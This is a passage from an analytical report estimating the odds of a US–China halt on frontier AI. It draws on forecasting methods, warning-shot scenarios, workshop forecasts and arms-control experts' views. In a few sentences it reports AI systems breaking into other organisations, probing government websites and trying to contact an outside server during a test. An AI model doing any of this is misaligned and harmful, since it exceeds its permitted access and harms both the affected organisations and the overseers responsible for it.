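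Experts with at least five years' experience were right less often (29%) than those with less (36%). High-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, against 41% for low-confidence ones, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. These subgroups are small, but the results give no reason to favor the most experienced or most confident experts.

Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. This is base-rate thinking without any actual cases. These students were right 33% of the time, the same as students who picked the outcome they thought most likely.

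In *structured analogies*, experts have to name real cases. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, which Armstrong wrote, sets out the procedure:

1. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible.
2. The expert notes how each one resembles the target and how it differs, and rates the similarity.
3. The expert states which outcome each case implies for the target.
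4. An administrator takes the outcome that each expert's closest case implies, and the most common one among several independent experts becomes the forecast.

The administrator does the last step so that experts can't list inconvenient cases and then ignore them.

Green and Armstrong (2007) found in *Structured analogies for forecasting* that forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46% of the time, against 32% for unaided experts. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Wharton Magazine compares that 60% with the 32%, which overstates the method's advantage because the 60% comes only from the best-qualified group. The fairer comparison, 46% with 32%, still shows a real improvement, though the method was wrong more often than right.

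The gain in accuracy may not carry over to forecasting a halt. Most of the eight conflicts were disputes between organisations inside one country, and hardly anyone alive has direct experience of negotiating something like the Baruch Plan. The experiments also measured how often forecasters picked the right outcome, which doesn't show whether the procedure can distinguish a 1% chance of a halt from a 10% one. The procedure is most useful here because it makes experts list and rate cases before giving a number, so they can't quietly rely on the one case that suits them.

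### Which cases get onto the list?

Both surveys contain so many examples of restraint because researchers looked for them. Nobody has listed all the technologies people were tempted to build, including the ones they did build, so the surveys can't show how often restraint happens. Verfassungsblog points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, while abandoned projects end up as footnotes or leave no record.

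Nuclear weapons partly avoid this problem, because historians have looked for every programme. States undertook or considered about 31 to 38 of them, according to Verfassungsblog. Ten countries are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, so roughly 70% of these efforts stopped short. That rate does not apply to a global halt, which depends on the leading countries, because the United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb.

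If dozens of forgotten proposals failed, the success rate in the table is far too high. The multipliers would still be right if those proposals resembled the failures already in the table, because each multiplier compares a feature's share among successes with its share among failures, and adding similar failures changes neither share. Medical researchers rely on the same fact when they compare people who have a disease with people who don't. But the forgotten proposals may not resemble the recorded failures. Baruch's proposal is famous because it was so ambitious, and forgotten ones were probably more ordinary.

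### Was it restraint or lack of interest?

Many of these cases are weaker evidence of restraint than they first seem. Armies may have abandoned death dust because it was a poor weapon. Verfassungsblog attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also held little energy. If nobody badly wanted these technologies, their abandonment is no evidence that governments could give up AI, which they do want.

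The essay replies that people also misread motives in the other direction, because later observers tend to assume that a weapon a state declined was never viable. According to the records, some decisions came from cost or doubts about feasibility, but others came from infighting, treaty commitments or public pressure. One can also look for signs that somebody wanted the technology. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. The Soviet Union's secret laboratories are evidence that at least one government still wanted biological weapons after renouncing them.

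AI Impacts' stricter definition excludes most cases of simple indifference, but the group's biggest doubt about its own three cases is whether anyone could have captured the value at stake. Geoengineering would cool the planet for everybody, so no company could charge for it. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more from an earlier Covid vaccine, since demand was not changing quickly. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Forecasters should therefore give these cases some weight, but less than the trillions of dollars at stake suggest.

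### Is AI worth too much to give up?

One objection is that even technologies people badly wanted may have been worth far less than AI. AI Impacts compares its cases with annual funding for AI, which it put at about $100 billion in 2023 and which has grown steeply since. Geoengineering and faster vaccines were worth more than that, so people have forgone trillions of dollars. But funding measures what investors have put in so far, and the objection concerns what AI may yet bring, including military supremacy. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that expanding a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. No technology in the table matches AI in this respect, so the objection is partly right.

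The reply is that governments weigh the value of AI against its danger. Suppose that a government expects a gain of *V* from more capable AI unless it causes a catastrophe, and that it puts the probability of catastrophe at *d* and the loss at ten times *V*. It should prefer a halt if

*d* × 10*V* > (1 − *d*) × *V*,

which holds whenever *d* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the loss is only twice the gain, *d* has to exceed a third. A larger prize raises the level of danger at which a halt makes sense, but it does not put a halt out of reach, because what matters is the ratio of loss to gain. Officials would have to believe in the danger first, and AI accidents are harder to picture than a bombed city.

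The calculation also assumes that both sides stop. If Washington suspects that Beijing is training in secret, it will expect stopping to remove only part of the danger and to give China the lead. The more valuable AI is, the more certain each government will want to be that the other has complied, and the less willing it will be to accept an unverified promise like the one the Soviet Union broke.

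## How much would an AI disaster raise the odds of a halt?

An AI disaster might convince officials of the danger faster than any argument. Campaigners and forecasters use the term *warning shot* for an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but not so severe that they can no longer act. Forecasters usually estimate how much a warning shot would change the odds of a halt by splitting the path to a halt into steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities.

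### A chain of five steps

One path to a halt that begins by the end of 2035 and lasts at least five years has five steps. The probability of each step is illustrative and assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

1. A warning shot occurs: 50%.
2. The American president backs a halt: 20%.
3. China agrees to it: 40%.
4. Each side can verify that the other has stopped: 50%.
5. The halt survives for five years: 50%.

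The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1%. Given a warning shot, the chance is 2%.

Each of these numbers is debatable, but none looks unreasonable. Small errors in the same direction compound, however. If the true probability of each of the five steps were a quarter higher (62.5% for the warning shot, 25% for American backing, and so on), the final estimate would be about three times as large, because 1.25⁵ is about 3.

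### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, used this method to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump later won. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of candidates, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. As Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains, 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, which Silver reported as about 2%.

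Trump's win alone does not prove the estimate wrong, but the odds from the middle of the race are better evidence against it. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. His early wins had shown that Republican voters liked him more than the pundits had thought, and that support made the later stages easier too. The endgame never took place, because he had already won enough delegates.

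Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, named the error after this case. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he argued that someone can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages. He wrote that people tend to choose middling probabilities, struggle to imagine how much they would have to change their minds if the early stages went well, and list stages that an event could skip. He concluded that nobody should use the method.

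That goes too far, because multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer when each one takes the earlier steps as given. Skipping the multiplication can cause the opposite error. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses a reported tendency to do this, which makes a long sequence of individually likely steps look likelier than it is. A campaigner who can picture each step towards a halt may make this mistake.

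Silver instead blamed his method. He said that he had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model, and that there was too little history to build one, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972. He later suggested that he should have started from 10–12%, which is roughly what Laplace's rule gives for the six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom lost (1/8 for six, 1/10 for eight). Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost. Wang, a neuroscientist and election forecaster, had relied on polls, which showed Trump ahead for months. Polls can't show the outcome of a negotiation that has not begun, so a forecaster of a halt must rely on subjective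 odds or a few past cases, as Silver did.

### The same chain with its steps connected

The steps towards a halt depend on one another mainly because the same fear drives all of them. If an American president is frightened enough to back a halt, China's leaders have probably seen the same disaster. Frightened governments also accept more intrusive inspections and are slower to leave an agreement.

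Suppose a warning shot badly frightens both governments a quarter of the time and has little effect otherwise. The table gives each step's probability in both situations, and the averages are the numbers from the chain above.

| Step | Governments frightened (25%) | Governments not frightened (75%) | Average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American backing | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
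| Chinese agreement | 70% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Working verification | 80% | 40% | 50% | 72% |
| Survival for five years | 80% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| All four multiplied | 22% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

The last column shows the probabilities the forecaster should have used. Once the president has backed a halt, the chance that the governments are frightened rises from 25% to 62.5% (0.25 × 0.5 / 0.2). The probability that China agrees is then 0.625 × 70% + 0.375 × 30% = 55%. A forecaster who estimates it without assuming that the president already backs a halt will get 40%, and by the end of the chain the result is a third of what it should be.

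A halt could also come without a disaster, for instance if scientists persuaded both governments of the danger. If this happened in 2% of the futures without a warning shot, the chance of a lasting halt without a warning shot would be 0.9%. A warning shot would then multiply the odds of a halt by nearly seven, and the overall probability would be 3.4% instead of 1%. Adding routes can be misused as easily as adding steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Silver's error, in which someone lists many ways for an event to happen, slightly overestimates each, and makes the event look nearly certain.

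The most important number in the table is the 25% chance that a warning shot frightens governments. If that chance were 50%, the chance of a lasting halt after a warning shot would rise from 6% to 11%.

### Guest's risk awareness moment

A 2023 report on AI safety agreements by Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, centres on what he calls a *risk awareness moment*, the point after which people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A warning shot could cause such a moment, but so could a new model or a gradual build-up of research. Guest thought an agreement to regulate dangerous training runs would need a risk awareness moment among policy elites in the United States or China, and probably among the public too.

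One alarmed country might be enough, because it could pay the other to join. Alarm might also spread. If American policy elites had a risk awareness moment, Guest was about 70% confident that their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year. If he is right, treating American and Chinese decisions as independent would be a serious mistake.

Guest then made his own estimate, assuming that elites and the public in both countries had become alarmed and that advocates were pushing hard. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on the deal they wanted and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would then follow, or about 40% for both. The corresponding figure for the first two steps in the table's frightened column is 35%, but Guest was estimating only the start of serious talks. He looked hard for data on how often countries conclude the agreements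 they propose, found none, and relied on his own judgement.

He estimated that a signed agreement would take about four years from the moment of alarm, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight. He started from how long past agreements took to negotiate. Nuclear arms deals between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average, and safeguards agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency took 9.4. His weighted average over five such groups was 4.5 years, which he shortened a little because he expected frightened governments to hurry.

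Guest did not estimate whether four years would be soon enough. If there is an even chance that the time left for an agreement lasts at least two years, and the yearly chance of it running out stays constant, there is a 25% chance that it lasts four. Multiplying that by his 40% gives a 10% chance of an agreement in time. If there is an even chance that it lasts at least five years, the result is 23%. Both figures assume that the alarm has already happened. The agreement he had in mind would regulate training but not necessarily halt it.

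### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the open letter that called for a pause, held a two-day workshop on policies to reduce the risk from AI. The roughly 20 participants were Metaculus's professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy. They worked in mixed teams, each with at least one professional forecaster. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus published the median. It warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

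The table compares the forecasts with events up to early December 2026. "Compute restrictions" are legal limits on how much computing power a developer may use in a training run. An API lets other software send requests to a model.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, in October 2023, but revoked in January 2025 |
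| US compute restrictions by 2027 | 15% | No, with weeks left |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | No, with weeks left |
| API restrictions and a ban on releasing powerful open models by 2027 | 5% | No, with weeks left |
| Firmware that tracks how chips are used, enforced by 2028 | 7% | Still open |
| US president takes a public stance against AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| Chinese president does so by 2025 | 5% | No |
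| Three of the largest developers jointly promise to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably, in May 2024 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Still open |
| Moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% | Arguably, in 2026 |
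| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | 2% | Still open |

The participants also gave about a 25% chance that Sam Altman of OpenAI would take a public stance against racing by 2025, and the same for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman did not call for a coordinated slowdown until 2026. The participants gave a 70% chance that a for-profit company would be the first to build AI as transformative as the industrial revolution.

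Their worst miss was on mandatory reporting. In October 2023, about six months after the workshop, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, without waiting for a disaster. A president can impose or revoke such a rule without Congress, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, 15 months later. Whether the 15% forecast was wrong therefore depends on whether the question was about a rule appearing by 2026 or being in force then.

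Still, one surprise does not show that the forecasts were bad. The five separate government actions with deadlines that have passed or nearly passed had forecast probabilities of 15%, 15%, 7%, 8.5% and 5%. On these probabilities, about 0.5 events were expected, and one occurred. If the five were independent, the chance of at least one was 42%.

Workshop participants gave US compute restrictions a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% if it did not, which is nearly a fourfold increase in the odds. In August 2026, Kokotajlo accepted odds implying that the Hugging Face attack had raised his probability of a deal with China from 15% to 18%, an increase in the odds of only about 1.2 times. A deal with China is harder to achieve than US compute restrictions, and nobody died in the attack.

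The workshop's definition of a catastrophe makes its fourfold increase hard to interpret. A disaster counted as "moderate" if one head of state, cabinet member or similar official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern about it. Many incidents would meet that definition, probably including the Hugging Face attack. A worried remark from a minister seems unlikely to triple the chance of limits on computing power, so the participants were probably imagining something much worse. As with conditional markets, part of the increase could also come from a common cause, such as rapid progress, that makes both disasters and limits more likely.

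The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. An 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030, at a steady rate, implies about a one-in-three chance by the start of 2025. Combined with the 30% and the 10%, that implies a 17% chance of compute restrictions by 2025, but participants gave only 15% by 2027. In another answer, the median number of leading developers when transformative AI arrives was four, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet one team gave at least a 51% chance that more than ten would be at the forefront in 2030. The two questions may have differed slightly in meaning, but small teams answering separately can easily contradict each other.

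Participants gave the transparency treaty its 16% when they could imagine China being far behind in AI. One of the workshop's four scenarios for 2030, "The Pause Perdures", describes a lasting limit on AI. In its illustrative story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians across five countries in 2026. The scandal leads the United States to propose a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and China complies to keep its access to chips. The story assumes that China is at least five years behind. Kokotajlo now puts the American lead at about six months, so China would need the chips less and lose more by stopping.

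### 2026 as a partial test

The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest we have come to a test of the warning-shot theory. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations. OpenAI later reported that its agents had probed government websites, though no one is known to have died in any of these incidents.

American legislators reacted within days. On 23 July, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, a Democrat and a Republican proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety, citing the attack (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security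 concerns*).

Some of the strongest proposals predate the attack. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is an emergency power over one developer, but it is closer to a halt than most of the bills introduced after the attack. A much weaker proposal from House Republicans would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, with no power to regulate or enforce anything, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

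By early December none of these bills had become law. The government still relied on Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers choose whether to submit their models for government review before release. A bill introduced on 10 November would make such reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Internationally, the results were a dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents. At home, the White House signed a voluntary accord with six companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

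Voters moved further than the president did. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Support for a halt depends on how the question is worded. When a pollster described the Sanders and Casar bill as a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, 68% of likely voters supported it, including 63% of Republicans, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

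In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two issues, and many people object to data centres because of electricity bills or noise. The new majorities are also too small to override Trump's veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, and an override takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat backed a moratorium, overriding a veto would take up to 31 House Republicans (about one in six) and 11 Republican senators (about one in four).

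The absence of a binding law after less than five months should change a forecast only slightly. Someone might have been split evenly in July between two theories, one giving a warning shot like this a 30% chance of producing binding limits within five months and the other a 3% chance. That person should now put 42% on the first theory (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.97)). The incident was also mild, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to an AI system that killed thousands of people.

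### Why opinion can turn suddenly

A slow response in 2026 does not mean that the next one will be slow. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how two nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before he joins. One person has a threshold of 0, the next 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

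If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would join him. A newspaper would report that a radical crowd rioted in one city and a lone vandal broke a window in another, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, by 1.

The same thing happens in more realistic crowds. Suppose that the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve centered on 25. About four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everybody does if it is 12.3. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, and no opinion poll is precise enough to detect the difference in standard deviation.

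Legislators behave somewhat like this. A Republican senator who privately favours limits on AI might support them in public once ten colleagues had, but not before. A disaster lowers many thresholds at once, but its effect depends on whose thresholds fall. Lowering a committed opponent's threshold from 90 to 70 changes nothing if the movement has stalled at four people. A much smaller event could restart it by lowering the threshold of one person near the bottom. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was a main reason why three senators from both parties began work on a joint AI safety bill in September.

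The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that people in Eastern Europe had hidden their real opinions because dissent was dangerous, which he called *preference falsification*. Each person's threshold for protesting depended on how much they disliked the regime and how much they feared it. When some people protested and the police did not shoot, others became less afraid. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In a survey a few months later, 76% of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

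Some people in the AI industry seem to hide their opinions. Coxon said that many of his colleagues privately feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After he resigned, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with much of his warning, according to Common Dreams. This fits Kuran's account, in which one person speaking out makes it safer for the next.

For the general public, the parallel is weaker. Americans can tell pollsters that AI frightens them without risking prison, and most already do. Any hidden support for a halt is among officials, executives and perhaps the Chinese leadership, who don't answer anonymous surveys. Kuran's theory explains why a sudden change is possible, but it offers little help with timing, because people's thresholds for acting are visible only after they have acted. That is a reason for forecasters to keep some probability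 on a rapid reversal even when every visible sign points to deadlock.

### Disasters that changed little

Public alarm often fails to become law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Four months after the shooting, 54 senators voted for a bill to extend the checks, six short of the 60 it needed. The bill's opponents were better organised and cared more about the issue than most supporters did. AI companies are also rich and organised, although some of their leaders now ask for regulation.

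A disaster can also lead to a temporary halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. It lifted the ban in October, and Congress never passed a comprehensive law on drilling safety. The industry was worth too much to the region for the ban to last, and new rules from the regulator let the government say the problem was under control.

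Covid killed millions of people, and some scientists and governments suspect that it escaped from a laboratory. Yet the World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement does not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Governments never agreed on how the pandemic began. A similar dispute could follow an AI disaster if a company blamed hackers, or if nobody could reconstruct what a system had done.

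The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was probably the most alarming warning shot in history. Within ten months, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But neither stopped building nuclear weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the hotline, and it leaves both countries free to keep developing AI.

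Some disasters would make a halt less likely. After the incidents of 2026, a Democratic and a Republican senator asked the White House for faster development and deployment of defensive AI tools, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). In one of the incidents they listed, a Chinese-made model had tried to connect to a server in China during a test. If Americans blamed a disaster on China, or the Chinese blamed one on the United States, each government would have a reason to race harder. If a third of warning shots led to such blame and ruled out a deal, the chance of a lasting halt after a warning shot would fall from the 6% in the earlier table to 4%.

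## What do diplomats and arms-control specialists expect, and how should experts be asked?

Estimating the probability that a warning shot leads to a lasting halt requires the probability that China agrees and the probability that each government can check what the other is doing. The worked example used guesses for both. Someone who has negotiated with Chinese officials or drafted the inspection rules of a nuclear treaty should be able to give better estimates. The specialists who have spoken publicly mostly expect no AI treaty soon, but they rarely say how unlikely they think one is, and they are much more hopeful about weaker deals.

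### What negotiators told Gladstone AI

In October 2026 Gladstone AI published the post *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had interviewed people whom Shapira calls "the top arms control negotiators". According to his summary, the brothers think there will be no treaty if the status quo continues.

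That condition matters, because the Harrises don't expect the status quo to continue. They think a rogue AI system will eventually kill people. In Jeremie Harris's example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Harris also sees a second obstacle besides the Senate. Even in a direct deal with Xi after such a disaster, Trump would need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to confirm this does not exist yet. The brothers want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools now, so that a hurried deal could hold.

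His point about verification would lower the estimates for that step in the chain. If verification would work in 30% of the cases in which governments are frightened and 15% of the others, instead of the 80% and 40% in the earlier table, the chance of a lasting halt after a warning shot falls from 6% to about 2%.

In July, Jeremie Harris had said on a podcast that a treaty with China was starting to look like something that would "have to be on the table". NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* found the remark notable because he has a reputation as a China hawk. His remark doesn't conflict with the October post, because he was talking about what might become necessary and the post was about what negotiators expect. But "there won't be a treaty" is hard for a forecaster to use, because one negotiator might mean a 1% chance of a treaty and another 15%.

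### The Geneva talks and what has changed since

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on accounts from four attendees, reports that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the American side, gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thinks they sought geopolitical advantage. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

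Center and Sullivan both represented the American side while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese delegate could fairly reply that the Americans were asking China to be careful with a technology while also trying to deny China access to it.

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former officials who worked on arms control, treat that agreement as only a starting point in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. It has no inspections and required little of either country. Still, someone extrapolating from the Geneva talks would not have expected any agreement.

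Center thinks that since 2024 more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, and China's leaders have begun to speak a little more openly about safety. But China now also has several capable models, which makes it more confident. He suspects that Beijing may see an opportunity for Chinese companies to keep spreading their models around the world while Americans argue about the dangers.

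Others put more weight on the hopeful signs. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that Chinese researchers and companies had raised AI safety with him unprompted, contrary to what Biden officials had led him to expect. When his interviewer asked whether those people have any say in policy, he conceded that it was a fair question. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Fudan University commentary, credits the presidents' May meeting in Beijing with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing, but notes that strategic competition is intensifying. Chinese specialists may have good reason not to contradict their government in public, so their publications are a weak guide to their private expectations.

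Even a willing Chinese government would need time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI, and that ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake. It expects the process to take at least one to two years, and not to end in a single bilateral arms-control treaty. A two-year process starting in September 2026 would end only a few months before the date by which Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated. The arms-control scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

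### Does Beijing want limits?

Specialists who are equally pessimistic about a deal can hold opposite views of China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, published an argument that Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. On this view, American companies would obey a treaty because American courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not.

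The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing distrusts arms control partly because it believes negotiations helped weaken the Soviet Union, and partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis left American and Russian leaders with a visceral sense that they had to prevent catastrophe.

The Geneva talks fit the second account better, since a government eager to trap the United States in a treaty would have had little reason to dismiss the subject. China's nuclear diplomacy also fits that account better. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, Beijing has traditionally opposed nuclear deals with Washington and has barely any agreements with it on reducing nuclear risks.

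A survey that asks only for the overall probability of a lasting halt can hide this disagreement. Someone who thinks China would sign an agreement and cheat might put the chance of a signature at 20% and the chance that the halt then holds at 10%. Someone who thinks China would sign only an agreement it meant to keep might say 4% and 50%. Both get 2%, but the first would advise campaigners to spend money on inspection technology, and the second would advise them to spend it on persuading Chinese officials.

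### "No treaty" and "no deal"

A president can make a deal in several ways, only one of which needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The table is based on a list in Mr. Sanctions' *Asking Claude’s Opinion* (2026), a blog post that relays an AI model's answer but gets this part of American law right. This report adds the row for dialogues and all the examples except SALT I.

| Form | Approval needed in Washington | Example |
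|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president's word | 2024 understanding on AI and nuclear weapons |
| Dialogue or incident channel | The president or his officials | September 2026 agreement with China |
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | 1972 deal with Moscow on incidents at sea |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both chambers | SALT I limits on missile launchers, 1972 |
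| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | New START, 2010 |

The Senate is therefore a good reason to doubt a treaty, but only a weak reason to doubt a halt, which might not need a treaty. In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican senators if every senator voted and every Democrat supported it. An agreement approved by ordinary legislation would need about four, because most bills take 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. An executive agreement would need none. All three routes require a president who wants the deal.

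Specialists' views of these forms vary widely. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress wrote that nobody should expect an AI treaty from the talks, but that the two governments could usefully share their concerns about losing control of AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because they include no enforcement or verification. Such measures reduce the risk of misunderstandings without restricting what either side builds.

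Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, makes a similar distinction in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). It thinks governments are unlikely to rebuild the old system of arms-control treaties in a world with three nuclear "peers", but it is more hopeful about cooperative agreements on AI in the nuclear field. China has also taken some steps without signing an agreement. It warned the United States and other countries before its missile tests in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations.

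The specialists are pessimistic about treaties and cautiously optimistic about channels and commitments. A halt would most likely take a form between these, probably an executive agreement reached in a hurry after a disaster. Of the people quoted here, only Jeremie Harris deals directly with that case. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026) also advises, in the rest of its title, against counting them out. That is sensible, but it is consistent with a probability of either 5% or 40%.

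If a US president agreed to a halt without Senate approval, the next president could end it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was neither a treaty nor a signed document, and the United States left it in 2018. When talks to revive the deal began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee against another withdrawal, and the Biden administration said it could not constitutionally give one. China would have the same worry about a halt. Senate approval would only partly reassure it, since presidents have also withdrawn from two ratified arms-control treaties with Moscow.

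### Turning opinions into probabilities

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-aligned neighbours was "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had all approved the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

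*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, and it begins with a question that they will all interpret the same way. One test is to imagine a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen up to 2035. If she would have to ask what the question means, the organisers need to rewrite it. "Will there be an AI treaty?" fails because she would have to ask what counts as an AI treaty. A better version would be "By the end of 2035, will the United States and China have stopped all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for at least 12 months, under an agreement of any legal form that lets each country's inspectors check the other?" The words "of any legal form" mean that an agreement can count even if the US Senate has not approved it as a treaty.

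Researchers based mainly at the University of Melbourne developed the *IDEA protocol*, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It works as follows.

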